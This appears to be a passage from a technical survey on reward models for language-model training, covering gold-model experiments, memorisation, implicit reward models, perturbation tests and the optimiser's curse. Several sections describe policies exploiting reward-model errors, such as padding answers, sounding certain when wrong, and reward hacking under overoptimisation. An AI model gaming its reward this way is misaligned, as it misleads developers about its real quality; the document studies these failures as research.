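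Sun and colleagues prove a lower bound on a model's agreement with the oracle, given its agreement with noisy labels. If the model matches at least 1 − δε of the labels, and annotators are highly reliable on all but a share κ of the pairs, it orders at least 1 − 4ε − κ − δ of the pairs correctly. Even with κ = 0, this guarantees better than 50% accuracy only if the model matches more than 98.4% of the labels. The ceiling on label agreement in Aouad and colleagues' experiment is more than 30 points lower, so the bound cannot guarantee better than 50% accuracy on data this noisy.

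### How experiments use a gold reward model

Experiments with a gold reward model avoid the problem of an unknown oracle. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a five-step procedure that many later experiments follow, with variations.

1. Generate. A policy writes pairs of responses to a set of prompts.
2. Label. The gold reward model scores both responses, and the one with the higher score becomes the preferred one. Gao and colleagues used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT to label 100,000 pairs, and kept 10% of them for testing.
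3. Fit. The researchers train other reward models on these labels. Theirs had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.
4. Rescale. They shift each model's scores so that the initial policy averages zero, then multiply them by the factor that minimises log loss against the gold model's probabilities on validation pairs. Noiseless labels make this necessary, because they show which response is better but not by how much.
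5. Compare. They optimise a policy against a fitted model, score its responses with both models, and plot the two scores against the KL divergence from the initial policy.

The gold model provides a true preference probability for every pair, so researchers can compute excess loss, agreement with the oracle and the noise ceiling directly. It also provides the true reward of any response, including the extreme ones that result from optimisation. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 test prompts, more than a million in all and far too many for human annotators to score. A later section covers how the gold reward changes with the amount of data and optimisation.

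### Where the gold model misleads

A gold model is itself fitted to a finite set of comparisons, usually human ones, and has errors too. If it overrates long answers, a reward model that learns the same bias counts as accurate, and a policy that pads its answers appears to improve. The experiment measures how well the reward model recovers the gold model, so it cannot detect errors they share.

The gold model and the fitted models are more likely to share mistakes when they have similar origins. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for all of them. Aouad and colleagues paired a gold model built on Llama with fitted models built on Qwen3. This reduces the overlap, though models from different developers can still have similar training data. Repeating the experiment with a second gold model is another check. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* does this and reports similar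 findings with both.

The gold model also becomes less reliable as optimisation proceeds. It was trained on ordinary responses, so it has to extrapolate when it scores the unusual responses of a heavily optimised policy. The gold score is therefore the weakest evidence of what people would prefer at the right-hand end of an overoptimisation curve, which is the part that matters most for safety.

Many of these experiments also leave out label noise. Gao and colleagues tried sampled labels but chose deterministic ones because sampling gave noisier results. Their models were therefore fitted without mistaken labels, which are a major source of estimation error in real data. Sampling adds some noise, but how much depends on the scale of the gold scores. If all the true differences in Aouad and colleagues' experiment were 0.68, doubling the gold scores would cut the share of flipped labels from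 33.6% to 20.4% without changing which response is better in any pair.

Even labels sampled from a gold model follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so they don't reflect cyclic preferences or lasting differences in taste between annotators. Gold-model experiments can therefore measure estimation error and the error from using too small a reward model, but not the error from assuming the wrong model of how people choose. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work.

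### What accuracy predicts about the optimised policy

Developers measure accuracy mainly because they hope a more accurate reward model will produce a better policy. Early evidence was mixed. Gao and colleagues expected reward models with equal validation loss to withstand optimisation equally well, regardless of model size and amount of training data, and found weak support for this with best-of-1,000. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that higher accuracy went with better policies overall, but that policies trained on similarly accurate reward models could differ considerably. The relationship was stronger for best-of-N than for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after RLHF.

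RewardBench 2 reports the largest best-of-N comparison. It tested 113 reward models on its benchmark, where most questions have one correct response and three wrong ones. It then used each model to pick the best of 16 responses to questions from seven other benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and instruction following. Average scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.87, which is strong evidence that the benchmark can separate good reward models from bad ones for best-of-N. But the 113 models ranged widely in quality, which tends to raise a correlation, so the figure is weaker evidence that the benchmark can help choose among the best few.

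The same benchmark predicted PPO results much less well. The researchers trained a policy against each of 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they were trained from a different language model than the policy was. Performance also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. The researchers advise developers to apply a top model's training recipe to their own base model. They reported the best intermediate checkpoint of each PPO run, which would hide any later decline from overoptimisation and may have made the reward models look more alike than they were.

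*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* offers an explanation for part of this. Policy gradient methods such as PPO raise the probability of responses that score above the policy's average. If the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the policy has little to learn from, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. The researchers call the spread of these scores the reward variance, and prove that the time needed to gain a fixed amount of reward is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of this variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of eight therefore doubles the lower bound.

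The researchers tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and a gold reward model. Five reward models differed in how many of their training prompts had responses from the policy itself. The remaining prompts had responses from UltraFeedback. They made the sixth reward model by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order.

| Training prompts with the policy's own responses | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
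|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed gold model | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

After one pass of policy training, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. Its correlation with the average of variance and the two accuracies was 0.94. With so few reward models, neither negative correlation is distinguishable from zero. The squeezed gold model also strongly affects the results because it combines perfect accuracy with the lowest variance, and the researchers note that the sign can change with the set of models. Among the five ordinary models, variance and accuracy on the policy's responses rise together, so these five alone can't show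 which of the two matters.

The table does show the danger of testing a reward model on responses the policy didn't write. A developer relying on UltraFeedback would have chosen the model trained on none of the policy's responses, which was the least accurate of the five on those responses. Models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. Accuracy also matters more in longer runs, where an inaccurate reward model's early advantage can disappear as the gold reward levels off or falls. For best-of-N, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal, whatever its variance, which helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-N results better.

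The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on which pairs it gets wrong. Shang, Strauss and colleagues show in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that in a simplified policy, the push on each response is its probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's average. Suppose a mediocre response has reward 0.5 and probability 50%, an excellent one has reward 1 and probability 1%, and everything else has reward 0. The average is 0.26, so the push is 0.12 on the mediocre response and 0.0074 on the excellent one. Training first concentrates the policy on the mediocre response, where it can stay for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, the push on it becomes slightly negative and the excellent response gains instead, so learning speeds up even though the reward model is less accurate.

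By the same formula, errors on improbable responses have little effect at first. Shang and colleagues prove a guarantee for such errors, but it weakens quickly with training time because the initial probability it allows these responses to have shrinks exponentially. The guarantee is also limited to policy gradient, whereas best-of-N with a large N searches for rare responses with high scores.

They used this analysis to design versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. Across policies from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families, these versions usually correlated better with results after RLHF than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation was weak in some cases. Because the weights depend on the initial policy, no single harm-weighted score for a reward model would suit every developer.

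Other proposals change what the test measures. *Reward Auditor* (2025) estimates how unsuitable a reward model is for realistically perturbed inputs, and reports a rank correlation of −0.88 between this estimate and the performance of the resulting policies under perturbation. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences, and reports that its scores correlate more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before their verdict. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated only 0.37 with performance after RLHF, compared with 0.95 for a score that also takes into account whether the reasoning was sound. But the accuracies all lay between 73% and 76%, and sampling error on a thousand test pairs would be about ±2.7 points, so such small differences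 could hardly have predicted anything.

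## What reward models memorise from their training data

The train-test gap is a single number for a whole dataset, so it doesn't show which training pairs a reward model has memorised or what it learned from them. To find out, researchers refit the model many times, leaving out different pairs each time.

### Counterfactual memorisation

The counterfactual memorisation of a pair is the average probability that reward models give to the annotator's choice when trained on the pair, minus the average when trained without it. Suppose someone asks whether a tomato is a fruit, and the annotator prefers "Yes" to a paragraph of botany. A developer fits the same reward model to 25 subsets of the data, 20 of which contain this pair. Those 20 models give "Yes" a 92% chance of winning on average. The other five give it 41%, 28%, 52%, 30% and 24%. Their average is 35%, so models trained without this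 label favour the paragraph on average. The pair's counterfactual memorisation is 0.92 − 0.35 = 0.57.

The two averages matter as well as their difference. A pair that averages 97% when it is in the training data and 94% when it is left out has a memorisation of 0.03, and so does a pair with 33% and 30%. The models can predict the first pair's label from the other training data, but they usually get the second pair's label wrong even after training on it.

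The average counterfactual memorisation over all pairs is the train-test gap in predicted probability. An ordinary train-test gap compares two different sets of pairs, one of which may be harder. Counterfactual memorisation uses every pair both as a training pair and as a held-out pair, so differences in difficulty cancel out.

### Fitting one reward model 25 times

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, applied the measure to two sets of human preferences. The 57,900 pairs from PRISM came from about 1,400 users. In the first turn of a conversation, each user scored up to four responses from a pool of 21 language models, and the winning model wrote both responses in each later turn. The other dataset, which they call Community, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 English-speaking users in India and the United States. A single model wrote all the responses in this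 dataset, and users picked the best of four.

Verhoeven and colleagues fitted a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B to 25 subsets each of PRISM and Community. They split the data by user, and each pair was in 20 of the 25 subsets. They trained for three passes because they wanted to study memorisation, although one pass gave the best held-out accuracy. The two extra passes lowered that accuracy from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community.

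Most pairs scored high both in training and when held out, and strongly memorised pairs were rare. To find out what distinguished them, the researchers annotated each response automatically with 84 features, such as length, emotion and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' own information about users and models, then trained small neural networks to predict each pair's scores from the differences between its two responses. The features explained 56% of the variance in the training score on PRISM and 63% on Community, measured on pairs not used to fit these networks. They explained 52% and 38% of the variance in the held-out score, and 39% and 33% of the variance in memorisation.

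The next table gives the average size of each feature group's contribution to these predictions, on the regressions' scale. The memorisation column comes from a separate regression, so it is not the difference between the other two columns.

| Dataset | Feature group | Score in training | Score when held out | Memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Which model wrote each response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
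| PRISM | User's preference margin | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| PRISM | Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| PRISM | Compliance, refusals and disclaimers | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Community | User's preference margin | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Community | Traits of the user | 0.28 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| Community | Length and complexity | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

### Easy pairs, familiar models and recruited users

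The user's preference margin is how much better the user rated the chosen response than the rejected one. Pairs with large margins scored much higher in training, but on PRISM the margin made little difference to held-out scores unless it was extreme. Verhoeven and colleagues call this misallocated memorisation. They argue that an ideal reward model would handle clear cases with general rules and memorise the close or controversial ones. Instead, training widens the score difference on easy pairs, which safely lowers the loss.

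Part of the PRISM result may come from the loss function. The researchers included the margin between the user's ratings in the loss, following a Llama 2 method that requires a larger reward gap for pairs with larger margins. (Their appendix prints the term with the opposite sign.) They quote the Llama 2 developers' observation that the term helps on clearly separable pairs and hurts on similar ones. On Community, where users gave no ratings to include in the loss, the margin was still the strongest predictor, so the loss probably doesn't explain the whole result. But the Community margins are estimated from prompts that several users answered, and only about 2% of Community conversations start from a prewritten prompt.

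Another, simpler explanation is that responses users rate far apart probably differ more in content. With a linear output layer, one gradient step on a pair widens its score difference in proportion to the squared distance between the two responses' hidden states. Pairs of very different responses are therefore easier to memorise, whether or not the preference was obvious.

On PRISM, the strongest predictor was which language model had written each response. The reward models learned to favour the style of certain models, and their ranking of the 21 models agreed closely with the users' own (Kendall's τ of 0.81 to 0.85). When a user rejected a response from a favoured model, the reward models did moderately worse if they had trained on the pair and much worse if they had not. The cue is partly valid, because some models do write better answers, but it is of little use in policy training,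 where every response comes from the same policy. By the dataset's own counts, roughly two-thirds of PRISM's pairs compare different models, so much of the accuracy measured on it could depend on a cue that is missing in policy training.

In Community, which has no such cue, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. The models weren't told users' education levels, so they could only have picked them up from the users' prompts and choices. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed. Almost all of them had joined in a second recruitment wave, aimed at people with less education, and Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the models memorised how the dataset was built. But the data can't separate the effect of recruitment from that of education. These users make up only about 14% of the total,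 so if their tastes really differ, the models may have scored poorly on held-out pairs because the sample contains too few of them. Recruiting more of them would help in that case, but it would not remove an artefact of the recruitment process.

### Length, compliance and other rules of thumb

Response length and complexity affected the reward models' rankings more on held-out pairs than on training pairs. The models usually ranked a pair correctly without having seen it if the chosen response was longer or more complex, but if it was shorter, they tended to get it right only after training on it. In effect, they learned to prefer longer answers and then memorised the exceptions. Those memorised exceptions don't help with new pairs, so the models rank them by length.

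Similarly, pairs were easiest to rank, whether or not they were in the training data, when only the chosen response did what the user asked. The models had to memorise cases where users preferred a refusal and, on PRISM, cases where they preferred a disclaimer or a response in a language other than English. Sycophancy had little effect overall, but one form of it, accepting the user's framing without question, raised memorisation on both datasets because held-out scores fell when only the chosen response did this. The models had therefore not learned to favour this kind of agreement.

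In a second analysis, the researchers replaced the fixed list of features with features learned by a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes its input with a few active features out of a larger set. They trained it on the differences between the two responses' embeddings. On PRISM, the most memorised pairs had very brief chosen responses, sometimes a single word, which fits the finding about length. Pairs with middling scores in both roles often concerned political controversies, where users disagree. On Community, the analysis found few clear differences between regions.

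### Limits of the memorisation study

The models in this study were small, and the researchers trained only about 2% of their parameters, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Earlier work suggests that updating all the weights might have produced more memorisation. But the researchers also made three passes through the data, which probably produced more memorisation than a single pass would have. The study is therefore better evidence about what kinds of pairs reward models memorise than about how much they memorise.

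Verhoeven and colleagues repeated the PRISM analysis with a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family, using fewer fits per pair. Memorisation was slightly higher, and the same feature groups predicted it. This supports the original findings for small models, but the researchers draw no conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters.

Each held-out average also comes from only five fits. The standard error is about 0.05 in the tomato example and would be larger for pairs on which the fits disagreed more. This noise limits how much any regression can explain. Because the data are split by user, leaving a pair out also leaves out everything else that user labelled, including other turns of the same conversation. But memorisation varied far more within users than between them, so differences between users are unlikely to account for the results.

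The regressions are correlational, so they show that length goes with certain scores, but not that a reward model responds to length itself. Counterfactual memorisation also misses any bias that is present whether or not a pair is in the training data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama initially lean towards words about agency, and those built on Gemma towards words about communion, meaning social connection. More preference data usually narrowed the difference, but it remained large after more than 630,000 preferences in models trained with a regulariser that preserves the base model's ability to generate text. A developer who found such a bias might wrongly attribute it to the annotators when it came from the base model.

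### Why implicit reward models depend more on wording

What a reward model learns from a pair also depends on how it computes the score. An ordinary, explicit reward model applies a final layer to the hidden state for the whole response. The implicit reward model of a DPO-trained policy computes the score as β ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)), where β is a fixed coefficient. Razin and colleagues explain why the two generalise differently by deriving how one training step changes the score of a response outside the training set.

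For simplicity, they hold the hidden states fixed. Write h⁺ and h⁻ for the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, and h′ for that of the new response. A step on the pair changes the explicit score of the new response by

η · g · h′·(h⁺ − h⁻),

where η is the learning rate and g is the probability that the model currently gives to the wrong response. The new response gains if its hidden state is more closely aligned with the winner's than with the loser's. Hidden states reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the winner should gain too.

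The implicit score depends on the specific words in a response. Suppose the training responses are single words and "Yes" beats "No". The loss depends only on the ratio of their probabilities, so training changes only the output weights for "Yes" and "No". "Sure" and "Nope" keep their original odds against each other, so their implicit rewards stay equal however long training lasts. With longer responses, training can even work against a paraphrase of the preferred response, because raising the probability of one word takes probability from the alternatives that the paraphrase would use.

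Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts asking whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agree and four that disagree, and the ones that agree were always preferred. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked these responses perfectly, on new prompts as well as training prompts. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%. Accuracy that far below chance means training had led the implicit models to rank paraphrases of the rejected responses above paraphrases of the preferred ones.

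The difference was smaller in their UltraFeedback experiment and in a second one with mathematics data. These are the average accuracies, for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters:

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (general chat) | Same source | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated responses | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
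| RewardMATH (mathematics) | Same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| RewardMATH | General chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The theory predicts the results for changed wording, but it doesn't explain why the implicit models trained on chat did better on mathematics and code. It also doesn't resolve a disagreement with the 2024 comparison by Lin and colleagues, who found implicit and explicit models about equally accurate on data from the training source. Across their shifted test sets, however, the implicit models were less accurate, by 3% on average and 7% at worst. Lin and colleagues trained the explicit models for one pass and the implicit ones for two, with different learning rates, so part of the difference may come from the training settings.

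Razin and colleagues prove that implicit models can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, contrary to one suggested explanation for why they do worse than explicit models. An implicit model can score every correct answer higher than every incorrect one by δ while the total probability of correct answers rises by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). If δ equals β, that factor is 2.7, so a model that almost never produced a correct answer still almost never does. They also trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start. The implicit models were 99.3% accurate on new graphs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit ones, but generated no correct routes.

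The choice between an explicit and an implicit reward model also affects the policy. Lin and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter policy with DPO, then repeatedly trained it further on its own new responses, labelled by a reward model. After two rounds, the policy's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with the implicit one. On the benchmark *RMGAP* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter implicit model scored 55.4% and the best explicit model of that size scored 70.0%, though the two had different training data.

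Even rising held-out accuracy doesn't show that a DPO policy is improving. In experiments on HH-RLHF, *Ultra-DPO* (2026) found that a DPO policy's accuracy on held-out pairs kept rising as the policy moved away from the reference policy, while its win rate against the reference peaked and then fell.

### Changing a response without changing its meaning

If the better response is also the longer one in 80% of held-out pairs, a reward model that ranks responses only by length, with longer ones first, is 80% accurate. A held-out test can't reveal this shortcut because length predicts the better response in both the training and held-out pairs. Perturbation tests provide the causal evidence that the memorisation study lacks. They change one surface feature and keep the substance fixed, so any change in the model's ranking must come from that feature.

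*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had an incorrect answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. An older model did no better than chance at ranking the shorter correct answers above the incorrect ones, but it usually ranked the padded answers above them. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, penalised padding, sometimes enough to rank the incorrect answer above the padded correct one. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model favours length just because the small models in the memorisation study did.

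The same researchers prefixed answers with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". Adding this prefix to the correct answer reduced accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored wrong answers higher without the prefix than with it, which would train a policy to sound certain when it is mistaken. Fein and colleagues found that scores also depended on the order of the answer options and on how closely a response resembled the style of particular language models. This last result agrees with the PRISM finding, which came from different reward models and data.

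Perturbations can also guide training. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) used simple rules to strip formatting, padding and stock phrases from each chosen response, and measured how much its reward margin over the rejected response changed. They then gave pairs with large changes less weight in the loss. A 4-billion-parameter reward model trained in the ordinary way scored 91.3% on the easy pairs of RM-Bench and 41.3% on the hard ones, where style favours the wrong answer. Reweighting raised the score on hard pairs to 50.0% and left the score on easy pairs almost unchanged. Computing the weights before training produced a worse model than ordinary training did, which suggests that the dependence on shortcuts develops during training.

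However, the *DynaCF* formula counts a "flip" whenever the model misorders the rewritten pair, even if it had already misordered the original. It therefore gives less weight to mislabelled pairs as well as to pairs the model orders using shortcuts, which may explain some of the improvement.

A perturbation can weaken a preference without reversing it. If the probability given to the better response falls from 90% to 70% on every pair, accuracy doesn't change. *Reward Auditor* tests for such declines under ten kinds of perturbation, including changes to the user's input and to the style of responses. It divides the average drop in probability by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. To test for significance, it repeatedly flips the signs of the drops at random and counts how often the resulting average is at least as large as the real one. A model fails only if the decline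 is both significant and larger than a margin the user sets. The margin matters because the test statistic is the effect size times the square root of the number of pairs. With 2,500 pairs, an effect size of only 0.05 gives a statistic of 2.5, which is significant at the usual 5% level.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searches for failures more aggressively, using a language model to reword the terms that most affect the score until the reward model reverses a ranking it originally got right. In another test, it adds a warning to the better response and a claim of being helpful and safe to the worse one. Both methods worked even on highly ranked reward models. The added phrases are weaker evidence than the paraphrases, because some people might reasonably mark down an answer that warns it may be misleading. The search continues until it succeeds, so it shows that such wordings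 exist but not how often they occur in ordinary text. However, optimising a policy against the score may also find them.

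## Why the highest-scored response is worse than its score says

A reward model may overrate some responses and underrate others, with errors that cancel on average. The errors no longer cancel when a developer keeps only the highest-scored response, because an overrated response is more likely to be scored highest than an underrated one.

### The optimiser's curse

Suppose a prompt has several responses with true rewards R₁, R₂ and so on. Suppose also that each score Sᵢ is unbiased, meaning that it averages Rᵢ over all the datasets the developer could have collected. Let b be the response with the highest true reward. The highest score is at least S_b whatever the data, so

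E[max Sᵢ] ≥ E[S_b] = R_b = max Rᵢ.

The chosen response can't have a true reward above R_b, so on average its score is at least as high as its true reward. Its average score is strictly higher than its average true reward if some worse response has any chance of outscoring b.

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They considered an analyst who estimates the value of several projects and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Ben-Haim (2019) reproduces their examples in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*. If three options have the same true value and their estimates have independent normal errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, it is too high by 1.54 standard deviations.

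Differences between the options' true values reduce the winning estimate's upward bias, but by less than the 2006 article stated. If the true values are −1, 0 and 1 and the errors have standard deviation 1, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time, but the winning estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. The article gave 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) later traced to a simulation error.

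The examples assume independent errors. Positively correlated errors do less harm, because an error that raises every estimate equally doesn't affect the choice. A reward model can therefore overrate all responses to a prompt equally without affecting which one is chosen, but overrating one kind of response can lead to a worse choice.

The assumption that scores are unbiased is also optimistic. Wang and colleagues showed that an unconstrained Bradley–Terry fit tends to overstate the lead of strong competitors before any selection, and the optimiser's curse adds to this overstatement.

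### Best-of-16 with a reward model that orders 75% of pairs correctly

We can quantify the curse by assuming that the true rewards of the reference policy's responses are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each score is the true reward plus an independent normal error with the same mean and variance. Aouad and colleagues also treat reward optimisation as a choice among independent normal rewards, but they model the comparisons instead of adding an error to each score.

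The scores then have variance 2, and their correlation with the true rewards is 1/√2, or 0.71. The probability that the reward model orders a random pair the same way as the oracle is ½ + arcsin(0.71)/π, or 75%.

The average true reward of responses with score s is

E[R | S = s] = λs, where λ = variance of R / (variance of R + variance of the error).

Here λ is ½. A response scoring 2 is usually both better and luckier than average, and since quality and error vary equally, each accounts for half of the score. In *Decision System Engineering*, Arbuzov (2026) calls λ the reliability of the score.

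The highest of 16 independent normal draws lies 1.77 standard deviations above the mean on average. The standard deviation of the scores is √2, so the highest-scored of 16 responses has an average score of 2.50. Its average true reward is half of that, 1.25. A perfect reward model would select a response with an average true reward of 1.77, so the noisy one achieves 71% of the available gain. Selection is worthwhile in this case, although the score overstates the true reward by a factor of two.

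The same calculation works for other levels of accuracy:

| Pairs ordered as the oracle would | λ | Winner's average score, best-of-16 | Winner's average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.21 | 3.89 | 0.80 |
| 75% | 0.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 85% | 0.79 | 1.98 | 1.57 |
| 95% | 0.98 | 1.79 | 1.74 |

The least accurate model gives the highest winning score because larger errors spread the scores further, so a high score after selection is not evidence that the reward model is good. The accuracies in the table measure agreement with the oracle. Agreement with noisy human labels would be lower, so a developer can't use ordinary held-out accuracy to look up λ in the table.

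### Scores that already allow for error

The curse disappears if each score is the posterior mean, which is the expected true reward given all the data. The data determine which response scores highest, so the expected true reward of that response given the data equals its score, however many responses were compared. Smith and Winkler recommend adjusting scores in this way and describe the adjustment as "disciplined skepticism".

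In the worked case, the posterior mean is half the original score. Halving the scores brings the winner's average score to 1.25, which equals its average true reward. But it leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so best-of-16 still returns the same responses.

Correcting scores for noise can change which response is chosen when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose response A resembles many training responses and has an error variance of 0.25, while response B is unusual and has an error variance of 3. A scores 1.5 and B scores 2.4. With a standard normal prior on the true reward, the posterior means are 1.5/1.25 = 1.2 for A and 2.4/4 = 0.6 for B, so A ranks higher after the correction.

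Noisy scores are overrepresented at both ends of a ranking. Arbuzov lists this among the consequences of choosing the highest of several judgments. If a tenth of the responses are like B and the rest are like A, the B-like responses account for two-thirds of the scores above 3. The B-like responses that score above 3 have an average true reward of 0.97, compared with 2.67 for the A-like ones.

Computing posterior means requires knowing the spread of true rewards and the size of the errors. Ben-Haim objects that it is unclear where these distributions should come from. With human preferences, a developer can observe neither directly. A developer who assumed λ = 0.8 in the worked case would forecast a true reward of 2.0 for best-of-16 but would still get 1.25.

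Ordinary reward model training is only a rough substitute for full Bayesian inference. L2 regularisation corresponds to a normal prior on the weights, but training finds the most probable weights instead of averaging over all plausible ones. Developers also usually choose the penalty by validation loss, so it may not match the spread of true rewards.

Evidence from a related problem suggests that shrinking the scores can correct the forecast. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) studied language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it does better on a small set of test items. With 16 items, the best rewrite's real advantage over the average candidate was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the setting. Multiplying the measured advantages by an estimate of λ brought their average to within 0.6 percentage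 points of the held-out figure, compared with 5.0 points uncorrected. Over complete runs, however, acceptance rules based on posterior means did not reliably beat keeping whichever rewrite scored better. Those runs reused the same test items, which a simple selection model does not cover.

In best-of-N, the winner's expected true reward equals its score if, for each prompt, the responses with score s have an average true reward of s. The scores need not be full posterior means, because best-of-N selects only by score, so the winner is a typical response among those with its score. This condition is hard to check for the highest scores. A developer using best-of-1,000 relies on scores that about one response in a thousand reaches, and a test sample of 1,000 responses contains only about one such response.

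### When more selection lowers the true reward

In the normal model, the winner's average score rises with N, and its average true reward is always half that score. The average true reward is 1.25 at N = 16 and 2.29 at N = 1,000, so a larger N always helps, but with diminishing returns. The optimiser's curse explains why the winner's true reward falls short of its score, but it can't by itself explain overoptimisation.

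The effect of a larger N on expected true reward depends on how average true reward varies with score for a given prompt. If average true reward always rises with score, a larger N raises expected true reward because it tends to raise the winner's score. Expected true reward can fall only if some higher-scoring responses are worse on average than lower-scoring ones. This can happen for several reasons.

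#### Heavy-tailed errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied errors with heavy tails, meaning that large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. They proved that if such errors are independent of true reward and meet a mild regularity condition, and true reward has a sufficiently lighter tail, then the average true reward of responses scoring above a threshold approaches the reference policy's average as the threshold rises. An extreme score then almost always comes from an extreme error, so the developer can't infer quality from it.

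Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is a standard heavy-tailed example. If the errors follow it and the true rewards are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, responses scoring 10 have an average true reward of about 0.4, and those scoring 20 have about 0.2. The average true reward falls from its peak as the score rises, but if the errors are independent of the true rewards, it doesn't fall below the reference policy's average.

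A KL budget does not prevent this. Suppose the probability that a response from the reference policy scores above t is 1/t². A policy that draws 1% of its responses from those scoring above 1,000, and otherwise imitates the reference policy, has an average score about 20 higher and a KL divergence of 0.08. Another policy gets the same increase by drawing 0.01% of its responses from those scoring above 100,000, with a divergence of 0.0013. Almost all the output is unchanged, so the true reward barely moves. Kwa and colleagues proved that with any heavy-tailed score there are policies with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small divergence. They did not prove that training would find these policies.

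They also state that with light-tailed, independent errors and unbounded true reward, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the KL penalty weakens. This claim needs a stronger condition than their definition of light tails. Errors with an exponential tail count as light-tailed, but if the true reward is again normal with variance 1, the average true reward of high-scoring responses can level off at 1. Normal errors have thinner tails than any exponential and satisfy the stronger condition.

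The researchers examined the scores of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion, to see which case applies in practice. On 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat, the larger model's scores looked roughly normal. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only improbable ones. A policy that used the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in score. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tests measured the tails of the scores, not of the errors. The results make heavy tails an unlikely explanation for overoptimisation in these two models, but they are weak evidence about current ones.

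#### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues suggest that the declines Gao and colleagues measured arose because the reward model's errors were related to the true reward. In their example, true rewards are normally distributed with variance 1. Errors are normal with mean 0 and variance 4 for responses whose true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero for all other responses. The score is therefore unbiased at every level of true reward, and none of the distributions has a heavy tail.

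Yet stricter selection can lower the average true reward, which is 0.74 for responses scoring above 1, 0.57 for those above 2, and 0.32 for those above 4. As the threshold rises, more of the selected responses are mediocre ones with errors that raised their scores, because mediocre responses are so common. The average approaches 1 in the limit, not 0 as the paper states, because the very highest scores come from the best of the noisy responses. It therefore recovers, but only at thresholds that very few responses reach.

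#### Poor coverage and extrapolation

Poor coverage alone can make a larger search harmful, because each extra candidate is another chance for an unrepresentative label to determine which response wins. In the earlier example, where each rival to a good response had only one label, increasing the number of rivals from one to ten lowers the winner's expected true reward from 0.73 to 0.04.

Errors can also grow systematically as the policy moves away from the training responses. A reward model trained on short answers, where quality improves with length, may extend the trend to answers so long that more length makes them worse. These errors all inflate the score, so they don't average out as noise does.

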